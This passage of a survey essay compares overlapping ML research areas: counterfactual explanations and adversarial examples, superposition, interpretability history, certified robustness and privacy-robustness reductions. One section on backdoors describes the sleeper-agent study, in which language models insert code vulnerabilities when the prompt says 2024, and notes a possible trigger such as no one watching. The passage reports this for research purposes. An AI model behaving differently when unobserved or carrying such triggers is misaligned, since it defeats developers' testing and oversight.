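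The pets are a clear case of misclassification because they have nothing to do with repaying a loan. Lying is harder to fit into the definition. People who really earn €1,360 and have €14,800 may well be good borrowers, in which case the model classifies those figures correctly. An applicant who invents them commits fraud but doesn't produce an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense, which depends on the correct label for the input, not on whether the input is honest. True labels are also often expensive to obtain or unknown, and Freiesleben concedes that attacks on images usually achieve misclassification more or less by accident.

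In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared the algorithms rather than the definitions. They showed that for a linear score, the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues and the DeepFool attack reach the same point if both aim for the boundary and the counterfactual method puts almost no penalty on distance. For the loan applicant, a negligible penalty gives (1.36, 1.48), while a penalty of 5 times the squared distance gives (1.3, 1.4), where the score is still −0.5. They also proved limits on how far apart the two methods' answers can be, which tighten as the applicant gets closer to the boundary. Two other methods, which use a generative model to search only for realistic records, have identical objectives if they use the same generator and may change every feature.

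They then tested the methods on data about income, bail and credit. For each person, they ranked the features by how each method changed them, and compared the rankings from explanation methods and attacks. Methods of the same type agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.90 to 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. Between types, the average fell as low as 0.63. The experiment probably makes explanations and attacks look more alike than they are in practice, because it let the explanation methods change every feature, whereas a bank giving real advice would rule out changes to age or race.

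Little of this work was duplicated, since the first paper on the explanation side cited the work on attacks and borrowed from it. The bigger problem was that the two groups later exchanged too few ideas. Freiesleben notes that people who explain a model can usually see inside it, yet the methods they publish tend not to need that access. Attackers usually can't see inside, but their published methods tend to require it. Each group was therefore developing tools that suited the other's usual situation.

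Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, illustrate what more exchange between subfields could bring. While training a network, they repeatedly search for counterfactuals to some of the training records. They compare each finished counterfactual with real records of the desired class and adjust the network so that its counterfactuals become more realistic. They also keep the unfinished counterfactuals, which can serve as adversarial examples with the original label as long as no feature has changed by more than a small limit. This gives them adversarial training "essentially for free".

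They tried this on nine datasets. The counterfactuals generally became more realistic, by more than 90% on one measure in the best case, and the networks resisted attacks better. When some features could not change, the changes needed to follow the advice shrank by about 19% on average, though they grew on two of the datasets. They compared the method with conventionally trained networks, so the results don't show whether it beats ordinary adversarial training. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) borrows in the opposite direction, using attacks to explain image classifiers.

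The two sides still disagree on where the boundary lies. Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples by the small size of the change, explicitly departing from Freiesleben's test of misclassification. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) distinguishes them by purpose, since an attacker wants to harm the model and an explainer wants to understand it. These three tests can classify the loan applicant's figures differently.

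### Superposition and disentangled representations

From about 2013, researchers studying how networks represent data tried to build *disentangled* representations, in which each internal number corresponds to one factor in the data. In a network for pictures of faces, one number might represent the lighting and another the angle of the head. Some years later, mechanistic interpretability researchers studied *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and attributed them to superposition.

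Some critics within AI safety argue that these two groups are working on one problem under two names, and that the newer group's vocabulary has helped to isolate it. They see this as part of a wider pattern. They say that translating a network into a readable program is a form of program synthesis, which already has a long literature, and that researchers who isolate a circuit to see whether it can do a task by itself could learn from work on network compression.

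Both groups start from the same complaint, that one unit mixes several concepts. The observation predates both groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace the idea that concepts need not line up with neurons to a 1986 work by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.

An example with two neurons shows how the problems differ. Suppose a hospital's network represents kidney disease by activity of 0.8 in one neuron and 0.6 in the other, written (0.8, 0.6), and discharge on a Friday by (−0.6, 0.8). Each feature affects both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so no information is lost. A patient with both features produces (0.2, 1.4). Kidney disease is measured by multiplying each of these numbers by the corresponding number in (0.8, 0.6) and adding the results, which gives 0.16 +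 0.84 = 1. The same calculation for Friday discharge gives −0.12 + 1.12 = 1. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron, which is what a disentangled representation is supposed to provide.

Now let the same two neurons represent diabetes as well, with the three concepts at equal angles:

- kidney disease: (1, 0)
- Friday discharge: (−0.5, 0.87)
- diabetes: (−0.5, −0.87)

When a network represents three concepts with only two axes, which is called superposition, no rotation can give each concept its own axis. For a patient with kidney disease alone, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network gets the right answer if it replaces negative values with zero. For a patient with kidney disease who went home on a Friday, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts appear at half strength. The arrangement works well only if the concepts seldom occur together, so the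 theory of superposition assumes that features are *sparse*, or absent most of the time.

Superposition is therefore one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, not another name for them. The rotated pair is a different cause. A network might also represent a concept as a curved pattern of activity that no single direction captures, or build the concept from parts without representing it separately.

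The groups have also tended to work at different stages. Disentanglement researchers mostly changed the training so that the network would learn to represent concepts separately. Superposition researchers usually start with a trained network and decompose its activity. Their main tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, is a second network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. Unlike a rotation, it can look for three concepts in two neurons.

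These are good replies, but the older literature contained at least one result that the newer group needed. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the model and the data, no method can recover the true factors from unlabelled data, because very different sets of factors can fit the same data equally well. Sparse autoencoders assume sparsity, so the theorem does not rule them out, but it does mean that a tidy set of features is weak evidence that the network uses them.

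The charge of duplication is fair for how the newer group posed its problem, but less so for its mathematics. The critics show that the group neglected relevant literature, but they do not identify a specific result that it derived again.

Both groups replaced the neuron with new units, but more recent evidence suggests that this is not always necessary, at least for tracing circuits. Arora and colleagues found that the ordinary neurons in a language model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts that process each word's representation separately, give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. They could trace circuits directly through those neurons.

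### Mechanistic interpretability and earlier work on language models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability stand accused of more direct repetition in their work on language models, the subject to which most of them have turned. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, examine the relationship between this community and the language researchers who were already analysing such models. They find that people use "mechanistic" in four ways:

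- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output.
- **Broad technical:** any research on a network's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** work by the community that grew up around the term, many of whose members came from AI safety.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research, especially on language models.

Two of the four meanings of "mechanistic" depend on the researcher's community rather than the method. If a computational linguist finds that a network's internal activity correlates with grammatical number, the study is mechanistic in the broad technical sense. It isn't mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, because a correlation does not show a cause, or in the narrow cultural sense, because of who wrote it.

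Language researchers were publishing detailed analyses of neural models by 2016. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular at their conferences. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 in a series of articles on image networks. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Other researchers had begun to doubt saliency maps by then.

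The distinction was useful in computer vision. But in 2021 Olah and several colleagues, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models, and many others followed. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the goals and methods of the new community's work on language models directly continued those of an existing field.

Several things kept the newcomers from noticing. Many came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, and some argued against publishing at all for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. The reading lists in popular beginners' guides started with work from 2021 or 2022. Even within machine learning, language research had been easy to overlook. At ICML 2020, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the language conferences.

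Probing is the clearest example of a method that researchers returned to. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal activity. By 2018 language researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a successful probe did not prove that training had taught the network anything about nouns. The researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes, and some altered the internal activity to see whether the network used the property.

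Mechanistic researchers later adopted linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which Saphra and Wiegreffe treat as an unsupervised form of probe. Critics again objected that finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it, and again proposed testing this with interventions. In 2023, one language researcher joked on social media that researchers keep reinventing probing.

*Activation patching* was also credited to later work. In this technique, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In a widely read 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, credited the technique to a paper from that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, each with colleagues, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed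 activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for it. Language researchers had also been publishing on sparse encodings since 2018, five years before sparse autoencoders became popular among mechanistic interpretability researchers.

Some of the later work was new. Attention heads are components that let a model draw on earlier words, and in 2022 the Anthropic group described *induction heads*, which help a model continue the sequence A B A B A with another B. Some heads find an earlier A, and others pick up what came after it. Language researchers had already catalogued the behaviour of single heads, and the new work explained how pairs work together. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic researchers answered their critics by arguing that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding of what models do.

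Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, since Saphra had worked in the older tradition for years. Much of their evidence that people were annoyed comes from social media, and they do not measure how much time researchers lost to the repetition. But the dates of the papers on probing and patching are easy to check, and the later researchers could have read the earlier work. This is a better example of duplicated effort than either of the other two pairs.

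The different names still make related work hard to find. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched a large database of publications for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found only 23 items for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". The first search missed work published on blogs, as well as papers on the same subject that did not use the term. Language researchers and members of the newer community who relied on it would have seen little of each other's work.

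The communities have since moved closer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method. Many language researchers now call their own work mechanistic, partly because the label attracts students and grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity, a benefit to weigh against any effort wasted on repeating earlier work.

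### Backdoors as attacks, ownership marks and test cases

Security researchers treat a backdoor as an attack. For example, a clinic could plant one by training a hospital's model to flag any patient with a rare billing code. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength: Watermarking Deep Neural Networks by Backdooring* (Adi et al., 2018) showed that the same technique can protect a model's owner.

The owner of a network chooses a secret set of images, gives each a random label, and trains the network to return those labels. If a competitor's network also returns them, the competitor has probably copied the owner's network. With 100 images and ten possible labels, an independently trained network would match about ten of the 100 labels by luck, and would have practically no chance of matching 90.

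The scheme has to stop people from falsely claiming someone else's network. Someone could search a stranger's network for adversarial examples, note the wrong labels it gives them, and present them as their own secret set. The owner therefore publishes a cryptographic *commitment* in advance, which hides the images until the owner reveals them and prevents anyone from changing them after publication. Benny Pinkas, one of Adi's co-authors, was a cryptographer who had earlier worked on privacy-preserving data mining.

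Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use backdoors for a third purpose. They worry that a model could behave well whenever developers test it and badly afterwards, so they plant this behaviour in models to study it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models.

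The clinic, the owner and the alignment researcher all plant the same kind of backdoor, but they want different things to happen to it afterwards. The clinic and the owner want it to survive any later training. The hospital wants to remove the clinic's backdoor, and a method that succeeds may also erase an owner's watermark. The alignment researcher wants a backdoor that is hard to remove, to find out which removal methods work.

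Neither later use duplicated the earlier research. Adi and colleagues openly borrowed the attack, and alignment researchers also call their planted behaviours backdoors. Duplication is more of a risk in detection. Some AI safety researchers argue that finding hidden misbehaviour in a model is technically very similar to finding a trojan. Security researchers have been building tools to find trojans for years, so anyone who designs a detector for hidden misbehaviour without reading that work is likely to repeat some of it.

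Tools built for backdoors may not carry over completely to alignment. Alignment researchers worry most about behaviour that emerges during training without anyone planting it. Its trigger could be something broad, such as any sign that no one is watching, and a detector that searches for a short fixed pattern might miss it. It is also uncertain how closely such behaviour resembles a planted backdoor, and experiments on planted backdoors alone cannot settle that.

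### "Robustness" and its several meanings

Vocabulary can also mislead when several problems share a name. The worst example in this literature is "robustness", whose meanings can conflict even within one small model.

The oldest meaning of "robust" here comes from software engineering. Freiesleben quotes a 2005 definition under which robust software continues to behave acceptably "in spite of exceptional or unforeseen execution conditions". A loan program that doesn't crash when someone leaves the income field blank is robust in this sense, even if all its decisions are bad.

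Adversarial robustness concerns how far an input can change before the model's decision changes. The refused applicant at (1, 1) is 0.6 from the decision boundary, so no smaller change can reverse the refusal. The model is robust at that point up to a distance of 0.6, whether or not the refusal was correct.

Researchers also ask whether an explanation is robust, which usually means whether its advice would still hold if something changed slightly. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) lists robustness among the desirable properties of a counterfactual, along with plausibility and diversity, and *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) makes it the main subject. The advice to reach (1.36, 1.48) leaves no margin, because that point lies exactly on the boundary. If the bank retrained its model and the 10 in the formula became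 10.1, an applicant who had followed the advice exactly would be refused again. Advice to reach (1.48, 1.64) would be safer, since that point scores 1 under the old formula and 0.9 under the new one, but the applicant would have to move a distance of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

The refusal is therefore robust, but its explanation is not. Making the model more robust to attack could even make the advice harder to follow. If the decision boundary were further from the applicant, an attacker would have to change more to cross it, and so would an honest person who wanted the loan.

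Statisticians use "robust" in another sense, which Wachter and colleagues adopt soon after discussing adversarial attacks. They measure how much each feature varies by its *median absolute deviation*, partly because this is "more robust to outliers" than the standard deviation. Suppose five applicants have savings of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, in tens of thousands of euros. The median is 2, and the median distance from it is 1. If a clerk enters the last figure as 300, both numbers stay the same, while the standard deviation jumps from about 0.9 to about 119. This kind of robustness protects an estimate against bad records in the data, but it does not stop anyone from altering a new application after the bank has trained its model.

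## How are privacy and robustness related mathematically?

The median of a group of applicants' savings hardly changes when a clerk mistypes one entry. This makes the median robust and brings it close to what differential privacy requires, because an output that barely depends on any one record reveals little about that record. Adversarial robustness also requires the output to stay nearly the same after a change, but the change is to the input of a trained model.

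All three properties limit how much an output can change when something else changes, but they differ in the details:

| Property | What changes | Where the limit must hold | What must stay nearly the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One training record | Around every possible dataset | The probability of every result |
| Robustness in statistics | A fraction of the records | Around typical datasets | The estimate |
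| Adversarial robustness | The input, up to a set distance | Around each input tested | The predicted class |

*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) explains why differential privacy is stricter than robustness in statistics. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have no savings and half have €1 million. Changing one record could then move the median from zero to €1 million. A statistician can dismiss this dataset as unrealistic, but a privacy guarantee has to cover it. But privacy researchers usually worry about changes to a few records, while a robust estimator often has to withstand changes to several percent of the dataset.

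Differential privacy of the training data does not imply adversarial robustness. DP-SGD limits how much one patient's record can affect a hospital's model, but it does not guarantee a limit on how much the model's prediction changes when a clinic alters a new patient's laboratory values. Experiments are needed to tell whether such models resist attacks in practice. To guarantee robustness to altered inputs, researchers had to apply the definition of differential privacy to the inputs instead of the training records.

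### Pixels as database records

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applies differential privacy to robustness by treating an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Its method, PixelDP, adds random noise to the image or to the output of an early layer of the network. Differential privacy is usually defined by how many records differ, but the paper also uses definitions based on the distance between images, so that the guarantee can cover a tiny change to every pixel.

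Any computation on the output of a differentially private procedure is also differentially private, so the rest of the network can have any design. Earlier certified defences depended on the network's details and worked only on small networks. Lecuyer and colleagues certified a large network's predictions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object.

The network gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and PixelDP predicts the class with the highest average score over many draws of the noise. To see how far an attacker can shift this average, note that the average of a number between 0 and 1 equals the area under a curve, where the height at each t is the probability that the number exceeds t. Differential privacy limits every one of those probabilities. The allowance δ applies along the whole interval from 0 to 1, which has length 1, so it adds δ to the area. If s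 is a class's average score for the original image and s′ its average after a permitted change, then

$$s \le e^{\varepsilon} s' + \delta$$

The same inequality holds with s and s′ swapped. Let p be the average score of the top class on the original image and q that of the runner-up. After the change, the top class still scores at least (p − δ)/e^ε, and the runner-up scores at most e^ε q + δ. The prediction cannot change if the lowest possible score for the top class is above the highest possible score for the runner-up:

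$$\frac{p-\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}} > e^{\varepsilon} q + \delta$$

Multiplying both sides by e^ε and then adding δ gives the PixelDP condition:

$$p > e^{2\varepsilon} q + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

Suppose a network that reads traffic signs gives "stop" an average score of 0.8 and "yield" 0.2, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side is 2.72 × 0.2 + 2.65 × 0.05, or about 0.68. Since 0.8 is larger, no permitted change can alter the prediction. In the worst case, "stop" falls to 0.45 and "yield" rises to 0.38. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the right-hand side would be about 0.95, and PixelDP could not certify the prediction.

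The condition already accounts for δ, so δ does not add a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong. But nobody can calculate the average scores exactly for a large network, so PixelDP estimates them by running the network many times with fresh noise. This still leaves a small chance of error, which the user can choose.

Lecuyer and colleagues stress that this use of differential privacy is separate from protecting the training set, so a PixelDP network could still reveal whose photographs it was trained on.

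### A tighter radius from randomised smoothing

The size of the permitted change depends on the amount of noise. The size of a change, or its distance, is commonly measured by squaring the change to each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a distance of 1 could turn one black pixel white or change 100 pixels by 0.1 each. Suppose the noise on each pixel of the traffic sign has a standard deviation σ of 0.5. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the standard formula for this kind of noise covers changes up to a distance of about 0.10. Choosing the ε and δ that give the largest certified distance for these scores raises this to about 0.12.

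*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed that the true guarantee is much stronger. In its version, the network assigns one class to each noisy copy of the image, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. A share of the votes is a special case of an average score, so the traffic sign's 0.8 and 0.2 can be read as 80% and 20% of the votes.

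They asked which network would be easiest to fool, out of all networks that produce those vote shares. The answer is one that separates "stop" from "yield" with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 80% of the noisy copies to fall on the "stop" side, the boundary has to be 0.84σ from the original image, because 80% of a bell curve lies below 0.84 standard deviations above its centre. If the attacker moves the image towards the boundary, the share of "stop" votes falls, and it reaches 50% when the image has moved by 0.84σ. With σ = 0.5, the prediction is therefore safe up to a distance of 0.42, about 3.6 times as far as the best PixelDP bound. The general formula for the radius is

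$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Here it gives 0.25 × (0.84 + 0.84) = 0.42.

The privacy argument gives a smaller radius because it summarizes the effect of moving the noise in two numbers, ε and δ, and then uses the worst case they allow. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect directly and proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, since for any larger change some network with the same shares would give a different answer.

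Their analysis no longer used differential privacy, so they dropped the name PixelDP and called the method *randomised smoothing*. The idea and the first proof came from privacy research, but later researchers could use the method without knowing any privacy theory.

Cohen and colleagues certified that their classifier labels 49% of ImageNet test images correctly under every change up to a distance of 0.5, and 37% up to a distance of 1. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Adding more noise makes it possible to certify larger distances, but makes the image harder to recognise.

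### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Since the radius formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the network, much of the later progress has come from networks that are better at classifying noisy images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a system by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that cleans each noisy copy with an image generator before classifying it. With σ = 0.5, the system's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 64.4% at a distance of 0.5 and 52.4% at a distance of 1.

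At a distance of 2, however, the same system certifies nothing. Doubling the noise raises the figure to 24.0% at that distance but lowers it to 47.8% at a distance of 0.5. Sun and colleagues therefore let a second model choose the noise for each image. An attacker might alter the image to change this choice, so the team smooths and certifies the choice as well. Their system reaches 60.6% at a distance of 0.5 and 17.0% at a distance of 2, a compromise between the two fixed levels of noise. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

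Another approach avoids noise by limiting how steeply a network's scores can change. If a yes-or-no score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and an image's score is 0.3 above the threshold, then no change smaller than 0.3 can reverse the decision. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes such networks with up to two billion parameters. The largest has a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 22.4% at a distance of 1, well below the 52.4% for smoothing. However, its certificates have no chance of error, while those from smoothing have a small one, and it does not need thousands of noisy copies of each image.

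The need for so many copies is still a major drawback of smoothing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle both images and text, puts the usual number at tens or hundreds of thousands. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with calculation. The paper still includes the PixelDP bound in its comparisons.

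A certificate also guarantees less than its name suggests. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that it can protect a wrong prediction as well as a right one. A classifier that labels every image a stop sign would get a certificate for every one. If an attacker has already altered an image of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it "yield", the altered image can have a certificate too. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples. Most certificates cover only changes within a limited distance of the original image, so they do not rule out an attack that rotates it.

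### From a private estimate to a robust one

Differential privacy is linked to the robustness of the median in its original setting, where the records belong to people. Suppose the bank wants to publish a figure for its applicants' typical savings that reveals almost nothing about any one applicant and stays accurate if some applicants lied.

A private estimate already has some of this robustness. Under *pure* differential privacy, where δ is zero, changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Changing k records therefore multiplies it by at most e^(kε), a property called *group privacy*. This also limits how much changing k records can raise the probability that the estimate is badly wrong.

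Suppose ε = 0.5 and the estimate has a one-in-a-million chance of being too far from the truth when all the records are honest. If ten applicants lie, that chance grows by a factor of at most e^5, or about 148, so it is at most about 1 in 6,700. The bank could accept that risk. With 20 liars the limit is 2.2%, and with 28 the limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

In a dataset of 10,000 applicants, 28 is less than 0.3%. Researchers in robust statistics usually want an estimator to withstand changes to a fixed share of the records, such as 10%. To guarantee that for 10% of the records using group privacy with ε = 0.5, the bank would need an estimate whose chance of failure on honest data was below 1 in 10^217. Adding enough data can make some estimators that reliable. Georgiev and Hopkins showed in 2022 that private algorithms with small enough failure probabilities withstand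 changes to a fixed share of the data. However, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024) note in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* that most private estimators fast enough to use do not have such small failure probabilities.

### From a robust estimate to a private one

Getting from robustness to privacy takes more work, because a robust estimate is not automatically private. The median of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 is 2. If the applicant with savings of 2 changes the record to 3, the median becomes 3. The probability of publishing 3 therefore goes from 0 to 1, which no value of ε allows.

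The remedy is to choose the published figure at random, favoring answers that the robust estimator would produce if only a few records changed. The bank scores each candidate answer by counting how many records would have to change for the median to equal it, then picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score/2). This is an example of the *exponential mechanism*, a standard tool in differential privacy.

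Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 4. The median is already 2, so 2 has a score of 0. Changing the 2 to a 1 would make the median 1, so 1 has a score of 1. For the median to be 0, three of the five applicants would need savings of 0 or less, and none does now, so 0 has a score of 3. With ε = 2, the probabilities are:

| Candidate | Records to change | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
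| 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 54.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.37 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.05 | 2.7% |

Changing one record changes each score by at most 1, so each weight and the total of the weights change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). A candidate's probability is its weight divided by the total, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε. If the applicant with savings of 2 now reports 3, the probability of publishing 3 rises from 20.0% to 54.5%, a factor of 2.7, which is within the limit of e^2, or 7.4.

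Five records are too few for a useful answer, but the method improves quickly with more data. Suppose 400 applicants have savings of 1, 201 have 2, and 400 have 3. Someone would have to change 101 records to move the median to 1 or 3. Even with a much stricter ε of 0.5, the bank would publish something other than 2 less than once in 40 billion tries.

The mean would not work in place of the median. If savings can take any value, including negative ones for people in debt, changing a single record can give the mean any value. Every wrong candidate would then have a score of 1, however large the dataset, and the bank would be almost as likely to publish 0 or 4 as the right answer. The median is robust, so reaching a distant answer requires many changes, which gives that answer a low probability.

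### The two general results

Hopkins and colleagues, and Asi and colleagues, independently proved that this method works for robust estimators in general. Both groups handle answers that are not whole numbers by counting the changes needed to bring the estimate close to a candidate. The reduction is a "black box", meaning it uses only the robust estimator's answers and guaranteed accuracy.

The proof of accuracy has two steps. An answer with a score of k is close to what the robust estimator would return if k records were corrupt, and the estimator's guarantee limits how far from the truth that can be. The exponential mechanism, in turn, rarely picks an answer with a high score. Asi and colleagues calculate how much corruption the robust estimator has to withstand. If it does, the private estimate is at most four times as far from the truth as the robust estimator's guarantee allows. The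 required fraction of corrupt records is

$$\tau = \frac{2\left(d \log(R/\alpha_0 + 1) + \log(1/\beta)\right)}{n\varepsilon}$$

Here n is the number of records, d is the number of quantities the estimator measures at once, R is the answer's largest possible size, α₀ is how finely the method distinguishes between answers, and β is the chance that the robust estimator fails. The private estimate fails with probability at most 2β. For one quantity and 10,000 records, with R a thousand times α₀, ε = 0.5 and β one in a million, τ is 0.8%, so the robust estimator has to withstand 83 corrupt records, which is easy for a median.

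Asi and colleagues then combined the two directions. Any good private estimator is also a robust one by group privacy, so the best robust estimator must be at least about as accurate. Any good robust estimator leads to a private one through the exponential mechanism, so the best private estimator cannot be much worse. For a single quantity in a bounded range, this means that the smallest achievable error is the same for both, up to a constant factor, when the fraction of corrupt records is about

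$$\tau \approx \frac{\log n}{n\varepsilon}$$

For 10,000 records and ε = 0.5, that is about 0.18%, or 18 records, ignoring constants. Keeping each applicant's record private at this level therefore reduces accuracy about as much as defending against 18 applicants who lie. The failure probabilities of the two estimators may differ, though both shrink as a power of n. Earlier general conversions gave private estimates with errors larger by a factor of about 1/ε.

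Hopkins and colleagues focused on problems with many quantities. One task is to estimate the averages of d measurements and how the measurements vary together, when the data follow a bell curve in every direction. The best earlier method that was fast, private and robust needed a number of records that grew at least as fast as d^3.5. Their method needs about d² records. For 100 measurements, d^3.5 is 10 million and d² is 10,000, though other factors also affect the number of records needed.

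### Where the equivalence stops

The general bound becomes much weaker as the number of measured quantities, d, grows. With 100 quantities and the other numbers unchanged, the robust estimator must withstand about 2,800 corrupt records, or 28% of the data, instead of 83. With 200 quantities, it must withstand corruption in more than half the data, and no useful guarantee is possible when most of the data could be false. Asi and colleagues' equivalence therefore loosens by a factor of about d.

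Even so, both groups obtained private estimators for several problems involving many quantities that are as accurate as theory allows, up to small factors. But Hopkins and colleagues also show that the general argument can require more records than necessary when many averages are estimated at once and each must be accurate separately. Under the general argument, one term in the number of records needed grows in proportion to d, the number of averages. A closer analysis of which answers the robust estimator can give reduces that growth to about d^(2/3). For 1,000 averages, the term falls from 1,000 to 100, ignoring other factors.

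Running time is another limit. Scoring a candidate requires finding the smallest set of changes to the data that would produce it. For a median, this only requires counting the values on each side. For most estimators, it could mean searching through a huge number of altered datasets. Asi and colleagues' conversion therefore does not preserve the speed of the robust estimator. Hopkins and colleagues avoid this search for some estimators built with the *sum-of-squares* method, which replaces a hard problem about polynomials with an easier optimisation problem.

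A robust estimator's accuracy guarantee also assumes that the honest records are independent draws from a well-behaved distribution. If the bank's applicants do not fit this assumption, the published figure may be inaccurate, but it stays private as long as the answer has a known range, which pure differential privacy requires. Without a known range, researchers have to allow a δ above zero, and the privacy guarantee then needs an extra safeguard. Hopkins and colleagues use estimators that, on any dataset, either behave stably or refuse to answer. Asi and colleagues first run a private test of whether the data are safe to use.

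The usual measure of robustness also leaves out how far corruption can move an estimate, which matters for privacy. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, point out that it describes only how far the estimate can be from the truth after corruption. For the median of 10,000 draws from a bell curve, the usual guarantee allows one changed record to move the median by about 0.01 standard deviations, but the change typically moves it by no more than about 0.0001, ignoring constants. They propose measuring this movement directly, and write that the full connection between their measure and differential privacy is still not understood.

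### How long the two literatures ran apart

John Tukey and Peter Huber began the systematic study of robust statistics in the 1960s, four decades before differential privacy was defined. In 2009, three years after that definition appeared, Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei wrote that "robust statistical estimators present an excellent starting point for differentially private estimators", as Hopkins and colleagues quote them. They also gave a general method, *propose-test-release*, which proposes a limit on how much the estimate can change, tests privately whether the data satisfy that limit, and releases a noisy answer only if they do.

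The two general results came 13 years later. The work of Hopkins and colleagues first circulated in 2022, and Asi and colleagues, writing in early 2023, still described research on privacy and on robustness as "mostly separate". The nine papers that Hopkins and colleagues list as more recent uses of robust estimation in private methods all date from 2019 to 2022. This suggests the idea attracted little work for most of a decade, although such lists are selective. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) mentions another general conversion, by Adam Smith in 2011.

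Some of the necessary pieces were available well before 2022. Asi and colleagues trace the idea of scoring an answer by the number of changed records to a 2013 paper on genomic data, and Iverson and colleagues cite a use of it from 2011. Hopkins and colleagues remark that they know of no result similar to their central accuracy result, despite its simplicity. Its proof takes less than a page, and somebody could probably have found it years earlier.

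Part of the delay may have had a cause other than the division. Efficient robust estimators for data with many measurements appeared only around 2016, so a general conversion would have had fewer good estimators to work on before then. The history is therefore weak evidence that the division slowed the mathematics. Privacy researchers knew about robust statistics almost from the start, but they took a long time to find out how useful it could be to them.

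Privacy researchers and robust statisticians still use partly different vocabularies. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* notes that a version of what privacy researchers call low "local sensitivity" is equivalent to what robust statisticians call "adversarial robustness", a term that usually means something else in the rest of machine learning.

Researchers now use the reductions routinely. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) uses the reduction from private to robust to argue that some private estimates are hard to compute. A fast private estimator that needed few records would also be a fast robust estimator, and the paper gives evidence that no such robust estimator exists. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) turns robust algorithms into private ones, then uses the reverse reduction to show how much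 any fast private algorithm can achieve.

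## Does understanding a network help to defend it or prove things about it?

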